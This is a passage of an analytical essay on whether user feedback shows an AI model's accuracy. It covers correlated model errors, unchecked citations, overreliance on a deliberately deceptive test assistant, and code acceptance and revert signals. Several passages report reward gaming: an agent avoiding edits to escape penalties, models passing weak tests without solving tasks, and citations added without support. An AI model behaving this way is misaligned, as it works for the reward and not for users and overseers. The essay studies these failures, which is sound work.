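Web pages aren't fully independent either, because publishers copy from one another and popular myths spread. When most of the top results for treatment questions favour the treatment, two of those pages will often be wrong together. So r for two pages is probably well above zero on some subjects, and the comparison with assistants depends on how much higher r is for two answers from a model.

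### How often models make the same mistakes

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, directly estimate the correlation between repeated answers from one model. They had seven open models judge whether a response matched a reference answer, ten times for each item. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the correlation between repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With p = 0.3, correlations in that range would mean that 3% to 21% of pairs contain exactly one wrong answer. The figures may not carry over exactly to an assistant's explanations, because these were fairly small models giving yes-or-no verdicts, and a long answer has more room to vary.

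Two wrong answers can also differ, which might at least make the reader suspicious. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from the same model were identical. The main test used models that can reason in writing before answering, with this reasoning switched on or off. On difficult science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65% of the time with reasoning off and 77% with it on. The figure was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions.

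Reasoning also made errors much rarer. On average, the share of problems that a model got wrong in more than half of its attempts fell from 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but when both answers were wrong, they would agree more often, and a reader could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation. In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 attempts, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. Pressing the button for another answer is unlikely to correct such an error.

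One reply is to take the second answer from a rival company's model, as *Search Arena* often does. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the figures that best fit the formula. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled how one sentence related to another, for instance whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. Kohli counted a label as an error when it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' error rates were between 28% and 36%, close to the 30% used above, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula, exactly one answer would then be wrong in about 26% of pairs, three times as many as at r = 0.8.

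So rival models do restore some independence, but much less than the number of companies might suggest. Kohli calculates that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators were worth 5.8, which supports the idea that people's mistakes are less alike than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports similar errors in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those correlations are based on the size and direction of errors in probabilities, so they can't be used in the formula above, and an event that surprises everyone will raise the correlation for any group.

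Rival models often give the same wrong answer as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% expected from guessing. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Anyone who wants a second model with independent errors may therefore have to accept a less accurate one.

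*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who saw all their answers and could recognise the correct one would nearly always find it. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A layperson who sees several models agree on a wrong answer may do no better than the students who saw mostly wrong search results.

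The choice of the second model matters a lot in a side-by-side comparison. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of answers to difficult science questions where at least one answer was wrong. In four example pairs of models, the share of these cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A company that wanted its side-by-side choices to reveal more about accuracy could measure this share and choose a second model that keeps it low.

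### Competing views and second opinions

An assistant can also present competing views. If a user asks why the ocean is salty, it could give the correct explanation and add that some websites attribute the salt to decayed fish. If it has retrieved pages by different authors, their disagreement is as real as it would be on a results page. But if it answers from its training alone, the same model selects the views and writes both sides, so a gap in what it learned from training affects the whole reply.

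Either way, the reader gains more than the company does, because a thumbs-up for a reply that contains two views doesn't show which view the reader accepted. The company would learn more if each view came with something to click, such as a link to a page defending it. But the reply would then work rather like a short results page and have the same biases, because one view has to come first and the model can describe one more attractively than the other.

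Finally, people can check an assistant's answer with a search engine. Someone who doubts an answer about a medicine can search for it, and a health agency's page may settle the matter. Searching gives people access to independent authors again, but usually neither product records the whole comparison. The assistant's log records only that the person left, and the search engine's log records a query and a click but not the answer that prompted them. A company that runs both products, as Microsoft does with Bing and Copilot, could join the two logs if users allowed it. Even then, the search is less useful as a check when the assistant wrote its answer from the same pages that top the search results, because any mistake on those pages will appear in both.

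## Named sources and whether users check them

Many assistants link to the web pages they used, so users can check an answer without starting a new search. This could make ratings reflect accuracy better, because users who found a mistake could mark the answer down. But hardly anyone opens the links, and people tend to prefer answers with links even when the linked pages don't support the answer.

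### Source first or claim first

On a results page, searchers see where each page comes from before they read it. Someone who wants to know why the ocean is salty can choose a geology department's page over a hobbyist's by name alone. The click takes them to the source, and the search engine can credit the click to that page.

An assistant reverses the order, giving the reader the claim first and then a small link. The reader already has an answer, so opening the link is extra work. If they rate the answer, the rating covers everything the assistant took from all its sources. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 88% of the AI summaries that Google displayed above its search results cited three or more sources. A thumbs-down for such a summary wouldn't show which page had caused the problem.

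### How a citation could catch an error

Suppose an assistant writes that the ocean's salt comes mainly from decayed fish, and links to a geology department's page, which says it comes mostly from rocks. For the link to affect the rating, the user has to open it, find the passage about salt, notice the mismatch and rate the answer differently. Some people will drop out at each step. The probabilities below are invented, but fairly generous.

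| Step | Share of users who take it |
|---|---|
| Open the link | 5% |
| Find the passage and notice the mismatch | 60% of those |
| Change the rating | 50% of those |

Multiplying them gives 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015, so the link changes the rating of 1.5% of users.

In the earlier example, users approved 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, so d was 0.10. If 1.5% of the people who would have approved a wrong answer changed their rating, approval of wrong answers would fall to 78.8% and d would rise to 0.112. The gain is small mainly because few users open the link. Even if everyone who opened it caught the error and changed their rating, d would rise only to 0.14.

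This calculation also assumes that the linked page is accurate. A reader who checks a citation learns whether the page supports the claim, but not necessarily whether the claim is true.

| | The page supports the claim | The page doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The reader is reassured | The reader may reject a correct answer |
| **The claim is false** | The reader becomes surer of a wrong answer | The reader may catch the error |

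If the assistant had linked to the hobbyist's page, a careful reader would have found the story about fish confirmed there. If it had given the correct explanation but linked to the cookery site's guide to buying salt, the same reader might have marked the answer down. Checking raises d only if people catch false claims more often than they make these two mistakes.

### How often people open cited links

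Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and reran their Google searches the following month to see what the results pages contained. Of 68,879 searches, 18% produced an AI summary. When visiting pages with a summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits, clicked an ordinary result on 8%, and ended their browsing session on 26%.

The 1% is approximate because Pew collected only the first three links in each summary, and some summaries may have changed between March and April. If 1% is about right, the chain above gives 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3%, and d rises from 0.10 to about 0.102.

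On pages without a summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits, nearly twice as often as on pages with one. Summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search, such as questions. RevScope's *Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 40%* (2026), a blog post from a software vendor, describes better evidence. Researchers hid the summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews, from some desktop users in the United States and found that a summary reduced clicks to outside websites by about 40%.

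Those lost clicks may have been as useful to a search engine as any others. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports on an experiment that found no measurable difference in time on site or returns to search between clicks made with and without a summary. Search results also increasingly put the claim before its sources. According to RevScope, the share of tracked search terms that produced an AI Overview rose from 6% in September 2024 to 61% in August 2026.

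Google recently began telling website owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and from AI Mode, its chat-style search. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* that owners are reporting click-through rates worse than, equal to or better than those of ordinary search. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* that an early check of ten sites found a combined rate less than half that of web search.

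These rates aren't directly comparable with Pew's, because a site's click-through rate is usually clicks divided by the number of times its link appeared, while Pew counted clicks per visit to a results page. If a summary has five links and people click one of them on 1% of visits, the average link has a rate of 0.2%. We also can't tell from any of these figures why people clicked. Some were probably checking a claim, but others may have wanted to read more or buy something.

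### Links raise approval even when they are bad

A link can affect an answer's rating even if nobody opens it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Participants read nine answers written by Google's AI, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines, and rated each on accuracy, trustworthiness and three similar qualities. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. One group saw the answers with links and another saw the same text without them. The links raised trust by 0.091 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

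For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also made a version with one link replaced by a bad one. The new link was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust in these versions was 0.021 points lower, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

Each altered answer still had its other links, so the experiment can't show how people would react if every link were bad. But given the margin of error, a bad link is unlikely to have reduced trust by more than about 0.05 points. Participants spent longest on the first answer they saw, and those who saw links spent more time on it than the other groups. Even for that first answer, Li and Aral found no sign that a bad link reduced trust.

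The answer about inflation was itself wrong. Its suggestions for fighting inflation included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Adding the links significantly increased people's trust in this answer. To raise d, a citation would have to reduce trust in a wrong answer like this one.

People who asked their own questions showed a similar pattern when choosing between two answers side by side. Miroyan and colleagues used the votes in *Search Arena* to estimate how features of an answer were related to its chance of winning. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so in an otherwise even contest, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised citation scale would win about 55% of the time.

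The researchers then checked whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported the claims they were attached to. They used software to fetch the cited pages and a language model to split the answers into separate claims. The model labelled each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

| Type of citation | Relationship with winning votes |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | +0.29 |
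| Irrelevant to the claim | +0.27 |
| Contradicts the claim | No significant effect |

Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect on votes either way, but if they are rare, 800 conversations may contain too few of them to measure the effect.

These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may win because it contains more information. Another of the group's experiments suggests that web search can improve answers in ways people notice without seeing links. The researchers compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the citations. Over 544 comparisons, 143 votes went to the version with search, 156 went to the version without, and the rest were ties. For factual questions, though, people favoured the version with search, which the researchers attributed to details such as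 precise dates, names and statistics.

So votes may well encourage an assistant to search before answering a factual question, which could make it more accurate. But they would also teach it to add citations, and would put little pressure on it to make sure the cited pages support its claims.

### Who checks an assistant's answers

People can also check an answer without using its links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three, chosen at random for each person, and wrong on the other three. One question asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Nepal and northern India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

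Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

Most people either checked everything or checked nothing. 82 people visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked, so in this experiment checking was almost no evidence about the answer. People who generally trusted chatbots more checked much less. Many participants said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but their browsing didn't show this pattern.

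Participants did very little of their checking through the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. They visited an average of 1.7 non-AI pages per question, or about 2,000 pages for 1,194 answers, so they opened the chatbot's links roughly 20 times, or less than twice per hundred answers. That rate is close to Pew's 1%, even though many of these participants were checking every answer. They did the rest of their checking elsewhere in the browser, where an assistant's maker usually can't record it.

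Being sceptical of the chatbot didn't reliably help. When people thought a question was too hard for it, they became much less likely to accept its answer, whether right or wrong. For each standard deviation of extra perceived difficulty, the odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by about 85%, and the odds for a correct one fell by about 79%. Across all the questions, people who rated the chatbot's task as harder did slightly worse.

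Participants had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. After allowing for other factors, the odds that they accepted the chatbot's answer were about three times as high when it was correct. A company that could record these final decisions would have a signal with a positive d. But the researchers collected the decisions in a survey, and an assistant's log would contain them only if people came back to report what they had concluded.

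It isn't clear how much the checking contributed to this. People who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Yazan and colleagues also chose questions that were unusually hard to check because sources conflict or only nearly fit, so a web search probably helps more with ordinary questions. But people who agree to install a tracking extension and earn money for accuracy may check more than most users do.

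### Site names can mislead searchers too

The comparison so far may overstate how well search rewards accuracy. People judge a page partly by the site it comes from, which Ieong and colleagues called domain bias in 2012. This can be sensible, since someone who can't follow the chemistry on the geology department's page can still guess that geologists know about salt. But people can also click on a page that is wrong because they recognize the site's name.

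The search studies described earlier show that the shortcut can be unreliable. Most visits to unreliable sites came from people searching for a particular site, and even PubMed, which has an excellent reputation, led people to many wrong answers about medical treatments.

After allowing for the number of citations, voters in *Search Arena* also preferred answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community platforms such as Substack, and social media such as TikTok, and were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. These effects were about a third the size of the effect of citation count.

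Voters may have disliked how poorly some sources fit the question and paid little attention to their names. The researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that its articles were often too broad for the question or too slow for news. Still, an assistant trained on these votes would be rewarded for citing TikTok more and Wikipedia less, which is unlikely to make it more accurate.

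Showing the source first therefore raises d for searchers who know which sites to trust, and may lower it for those loyal to bad ones. No study here measures the balance between the two groups. A clearer advantage of search is that it can link each click to one page. If a site proves unreliable, engineers can lower its ranking whatever its visitors think of it.

### Finding errors when most users never click

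Citations could still improve accuracy even if few people open them. Suppose a million people are about to approve a wrong answer, and 0.3% of them change their rating after following a link. Those 3,000 corrections would easily be enough to demote a web page whose text stays the same. But an assistant's answers vary, so the corrections would be scattered across different versions. They would also be hard to distinguish from low ratings given for other reasons, such as length or tone. A button for reporting a bad citation would give the company a much clearer signal, though only from people who had opened the link.

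Outside auditors can check links that ordinary users ignore. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, paid 34 people to examine how four early systems answered 1,450 queries. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The raters scored each answer for usefulness before examining its citations, much as an ordinary user would.

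| System | Citations that supported their sentence | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.96, so the systems with the worst citations seemed the most useful. YouChat had the highest usefulness score even though its citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences.

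A correlation based on four averages is weak evidence, and it doesn't mean that people like bad citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying caused it. Bing Chat often stayed close to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. For example, when the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. A system that strayed further from its sources could write a more relevant answer, but the sources would support it less.

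The audit took place in early 2023, so its percentages aren't reliable for current assistants. Later researchers saw similar problems on a small scale. Li and Aral collected nine answers from Google in January 2024 and found that two contained errors or misused their sources. When Yazan and colleagues were preparing their chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with web search, it sometimes gave broken links and they had to generate new answers. Neither group was trying to estimate an error rate.

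The raters in the 2023 audit took about four minutes to check each answer with citations by hand, and earned a dollar for it. At that rate, a company could afford to check thousands of answers, but few users would spend four minutes checking one.

Software can open every link, so checking doesn't have to rely on users doing it. Miroyan and colleagues built a system that did this for their 800 conversations. They stopped there because some pages were hard to download and the language model was expensive to run. Like careful readers, though, automatic checkers can miss errors in the source itself. If an assistant accurately repeats the hobbyist's story about fish and links to it, the citation will pass.

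A company could also show users the result of such a check. Li and Aral tested a version of this by colouring parts of the answers. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers themselves chose which parts to colour. Overall, the colours lowered trust by 0.157 points, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours. In a separate group of participants, a bad link had made almost no difference to trust, so warnings visible without clicking seem to have more effect.

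Visible warnings could therefore raise d, as long as they appear mostly on false claims. A checker that often flagged true claims would lower trust in correct answers too. If the checker is good enough to improve users' ratings, the company could train the assistant directly on the checker's verdicts. The assistant might then become more accurate, but by learning from the checker rather than from its users.

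## Questions whose answers users can check for themselves

People can judge some answers without opening a source or relying on a checker. They know which website they were looking for, and they can tell whether a rewritten email still says what they meant or whether a program crashes. Usage signals should follow correctness most closely for these requests. How much a search engine or an assistant can learn about accuracy from its users therefore depends partly on what they ask it.

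### Searches for a particular site

Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) divides searches into navigational queries ("Greyhound Bus"), informational queries ("normocytic anemia"), and transactional queries, in which people want to do something, such as buy a camera or download a file.

A navigational query usually has only one right result. For "haaretz", the name of an Israeli newspaper, it is the newspaper's own site, in any of its editions. The searcher recognises it immediately and rejects anything else, so d should be close to 1. The main exception is a site that imitates the real one.

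Someone who asks whether zinc shortens a cold doesn't already know the right answer. On White's medical questions, satisfied clicks led to a correct page only about half the time.

When a search engine finds the site someone wants, clicks may be only part of the reason. Broder thought that the links between websites, and the words in those links, seemed crucial for navigational queries.

### How many searches are navigational

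Broder estimated the share in two ways at AltaVista, then a popular search engine. In 2001 a pop-up survey asked users whether they wanted a specific website they already had in mind, and 24.5% of the 3,190 replies were yes. Broder also judged the aim of each of 400 queries from AltaVista's log. Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used software to classify more than 1.5 million queries from a search engine's log.

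| | Navigational | Informational | Transactional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broder, survey | 24.5% | about 39% | about 36% |
| Broder, log | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| Jansen and colleagues, log | about 10% | over 80% | about 10% |

The estimates differ partly because the survey asked people what they wanted, while the software had to infer it from a few words. Someone who types "Don Knuth", one of Broder's examples, may want the computer scientist's home page or want to know who he is. Jansen and colleagues' software gave the same label as they did to 74% of 400 queries. Most of the other queries were vague or had several aims. With that many doubtful cases, the true navigational share in their log could be well above or below 10%.

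Only about 10% of the people who saw the survey pop-up answered it, and they weren't typical. Fewer than 1% of their searches were for sexual content, compared with about 12% of searches in the log.

Navigational queries were a minority by all of these estimates. Some transactional queries are also easy to check. Someone who wants to download a song soon finds out whether the file is there, but a shopper may never learn that another shop was cheaper.

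### What people ask assistants

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations, while computer programming made up only a small share.

Newer figures come from OpenAI, which uses a language model to classify a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) gives the shares for September 2026, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information seeking at about one message in five. The table adds a rough guide to how a user would discover a mistake in each kind of answer.

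| Request | Share of messages | How a mistake shows | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, maths and data | 4.6% | The code fails or the numbers look wrong | Often within minutes |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | The user looks at the result | At once |
| Writing | 21.4% | The user reads the text | At once, if they know what it should say |
| Seeking information | about 20% | The user checks another source | Only if they check |
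| Practical guidance | 28.1% | The user follows the advice | Minutes to years, or never |

The remaining sixth or so is chat and other uses.

Users can often check an assistant's help with writing because they wrote the original text. According to National Review, about two thirds of writing messages in the 2025 study asked ChatGPT to modify the user's own text. If the assistant changes "I can't come on Tuesday" to "I can't come until Tuesday" in an email, the person who wrote it will probably notice. But the two thirds also include translations, which users often can't check because they don't know the other language.

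Seeking information is the closest equivalent to an informational search, and users can judge the answer no better than they can in a search. Practical guidance varies in how soon users can check it. They find out in minutes whether advice on clearing a paper jam works, but may need months to judge an exercise plan.

The share for programming is low partly because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents technical uses. Programming, maths and data made up 13.5% of messages in July 2024, and OpenAI suggests that Codex is drawing such work away from ChatGPT. By contrast, Anthropic found that 36% of messages to its assistant, Claude, concerned coding, according to The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for 'practical guidance'*.

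OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or complete a task at work as outside it. Outside work, they most often asked for information. A user can at least inspect a finished spreadsheet or letter. But work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages on personal accounts between July 2024 and September 2026, so a growing majority of what OpenAI can learn from these accounts comes from use outside work.

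### Averaging over a mix of questions

The average d depends on the mix of requests. Suppose d is 0.8 for navigational queries, 0.5 for code that the user runs, and 0.1 for everything else, and that 5% of requests to an assistant are navigational. All these numbers are invented. If answers of every kind are equally likely to be correct, the overall d is the average of the three values, weighted by how common each kind of request is.

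| | Navigational | Runnable code | Other | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.275 |
| Assistant | 5% | 20% | 75% | 0.215 |

For the search engine, the sum is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. For the assistant, it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.215.

The search engine has the higher average, but the order depends on the mix of requests. If 10% of queries are navigational, which is Jansen and colleagues' figure, the search engine's average drops to 0.17. If 36% of an assistant's requests were for runnable code, as a generous reading of the Claude figure would suggest, the assistant's average would rise to about 0.28. With only 5% code, closer to ChatGPT's figure, it would be about 0.16. Rewrites of the user's own text could make up much of the difference, if users catch mistakes in them as reliably as in code.

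More importantly, the average doesn't show whether users reward accuracy in the 75% of answers they can't easily check. In the table, d for those answers is 0.1 in both systems. If it were −0.1, meaning that users favoured wrong answers, the average would still be positive: 0.125 for the search engine and 0.065 for the assistant. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that its users rewarded accuracy, even though they were rewarding mistakes in three quarters of cases.

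The assumption of equal accuracy matters as well. Suppose half of an assistant's requests are for code and half are for medical facts, and it answers 90% of the code requests and 50% of the medical ones correctly. Users approve 90% of the code answers and 50% of the medical ones, whether or not the answers are correct, so d is 0 within each subject. When the subjects are pooled, users approve 76% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones, because code makes up a larger share of the correct answers. The overall d of 0.19 is entirely due to the difference between subjects. Training on these approvals might teach the assistant to steer conversations towards code, but not to give better medical answers.

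A company can avoid this mistake by calculating d separately for each kind of question. To do this, it needs a sample of answers whose correctness it already knows, which is hardest to get for questions users can't check.

### A check that took less than a minute

Users may not check an answer even when checking is easy. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, gave 917 people in the United States and Britain questions about news and history, along with YouTube videos that contained the answers. One question was what the thieves dropped in the 2025 Louvre robbery (Empress Eugénie's diadem). Some participants had only the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos.

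Participants answered three questions in each of three rounds. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third without warning. The researchers recorded whether each participant had watched more than half of the segment containing the answer. The table shows the approximate share of correct answers for the longer videos, which ran one to five minutes.

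| | Watched the segment | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant, third round | 81% | around 20% |

People who relied on the deceptive assistant did much worse than people who had neither an assistant nor the relevant part of the video. Those who had watched that part scored only about 5 points lower than the group without an assistant. Results were similar for videos under a minute. Accuracy also fell to around 20% among those who hadn't watched, and it fell by about 9 points among those who had.

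Participants rated their confidence in their own answers at around 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent. These were not ratings of the assistant's answers, but someone that sure of a false answer is unlikely to give the assistant a thumbs-down.

Watching the video would have exposed the error, and the short videos lasted less than a minute. Yet in the deceptive round, people hadn't watched the relevant segment for 45% of the questions about short videos and 60% of the questions about long ones. Two rounds of good answers may have encouraged this, since people watched less and asked the assistant more as the experiment went on. In ordinary use, answers that people can check might likewise build trust that carries over to answers they can't check.

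Some participants did become suspicious. In the third round, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant segment for 15.7% of the short-video questions when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. For long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. If a company treated not checking the video as a favourable signal, d would be roughly 0.08 for short videos and 0.04 for long ones. The signal would be somewhat sensitive to correctness, but the company would have to see what people watched after reading the answer.

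People chose whether to watch, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways. This assistant was also unusually misleading. The researchers had told it never to hedge, and about 90% of its answers in the last round were wrong. People have less reason to suspect an assistant that makes only occasional mistakes, though one that expresses uncertainty might prompt more of them to check.

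### Accepting code before running it

Programming assistants offer the best chance of learning from checkable answers, because programmers can run the code they get. But the most plentiful feedback often comes before anyone runs the code. The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next action and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes training the model directly on which suggestions people accepted, using reinforcement learning, which gives each action a numerical reward and makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

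Their simplified example gives the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that users are more than 25% likely to accept. The formula doesn't include whether the code is correct, so a suggestion with a hidden bug gets the full 0.75 if it looks right and the user accepts it.

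The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, people would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had apparently learned mainly to leave out suggestions that people would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it doesn't mean the accepted code contained fewer errors.

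Rejections are ambiguous too. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes another system trained on acceptances, which counts a suggestion as bad if the programmer ignores it. But a correct edit can still be unwanted, as *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by a team at Microsoft, points out. When the team stopped Copilot from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, although the model was the same. A company that used dismissals to measure errors would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved a lot.

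Code completions often can't be checked by running them because they are fragments, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods. The Copilot team trained its model on grades from another language model instead of on acceptances. The team still measured how much of the accepted text programmers kept, since someone may accept a promising start and then delete most of it.

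### Code that people keep

Whether users keep code after accepting it is probably a better signal than acceptance itself, because by then they have had time to run it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training Cursor's coding agent on users' responses, with new versions as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often than before, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

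The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It would have edited less and less if the developers hadn't noticed the drop and changed the reward. The model in *CharacterFlywheel* had the opposite problem and learned from thumbs-ups to ask too few clarifying questions. In both cases, the signal covered only some of the ways an assistant can be unhelpful.

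Larger changes leave a longer record. Programmers usually submit them as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the product. If a change causes trouble, someone can undo it with another change, called a revert. A revert is much stronger evidence that a change was faulty than the lack of one is that the change was sound. For example, suppose a team merges 10,000 changes, of which 1,000 contain a serious error, and later reverts 20% of the faulty changes and 0.5% of the sound ones.

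| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| Kept | 800 | 8,955 | 9,755 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the reverted changes, 82% were faulty, but 8.2% of the kept changes were faulty too, only slightly below the 10% rate among all changes. If "kept" is the favourable signal, d is 0.995 − 0.80 = 0.195.

Suppose the team gets busier and catches only 10% of the faulty changes. Reverts fall from 245 to 145, so quality appears to have improved, but the number of faulty changes left in the product rises from 800 to 900.

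This possibility makes real revert rates hard to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. Output per active developer doubled, from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Developers also didn't seem to spend the two weeks after AI-written changes repairing them, since they were no more likely to open a bug fix than to start a new feature.

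Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%, so software may have caught some errors that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues take the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts and follow-up fixes can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

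Checking has declined similarly in publicly available code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically reviewed at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than the rest, though the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. Colleagues used to look at most code before it was merged. As that becomes less common, a merge becomes a weaker signal for a company that trains on merged code.

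### Errors that pass the tests

Tested code can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks for a function that identifies leap years, and the assistant writes one that accepts every year divisible by four. The user tries 2023, 2024 and 2028, gets the right answer each time and keeps the code. The function is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Unless the user works with dates in those years, they may never notice the error.

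Cursor's developers have discussed the same problem, according to a summary by ZenML. If the tests cover too little, a model can pass them without solving the task, sometimes by making unrelated changes. Tests also reveal little about whether the code is well written.

Some errors come from facts that the user doesn't know. If someone asks for a program to calculate their tax and the assistant uses last year's rates, the program will run without errors and print a plausible number. The user can see that the program runs, but can't judge the number any better than a patient can judge a medical claim. Some of the runnable code in the calculation above therefore belongs with the answers that users can't check.

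More thorough tests would catch more of these errors. A company with such tests can also train its model on them without waiting for user feedback.

### Advice with delayed results

Practical guidance is the largest category of ChatGPT use, and its results often come too late to appear in the assistant's log. A person who follows a bad exercise plan may get hurt weeks later and never mention it to the assistant. Cursor's developers usually get feedback within an hour of an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That works when the user comes back for the result, as a programmer does, but someone who asked how to treat a cold has no particular reason to return.

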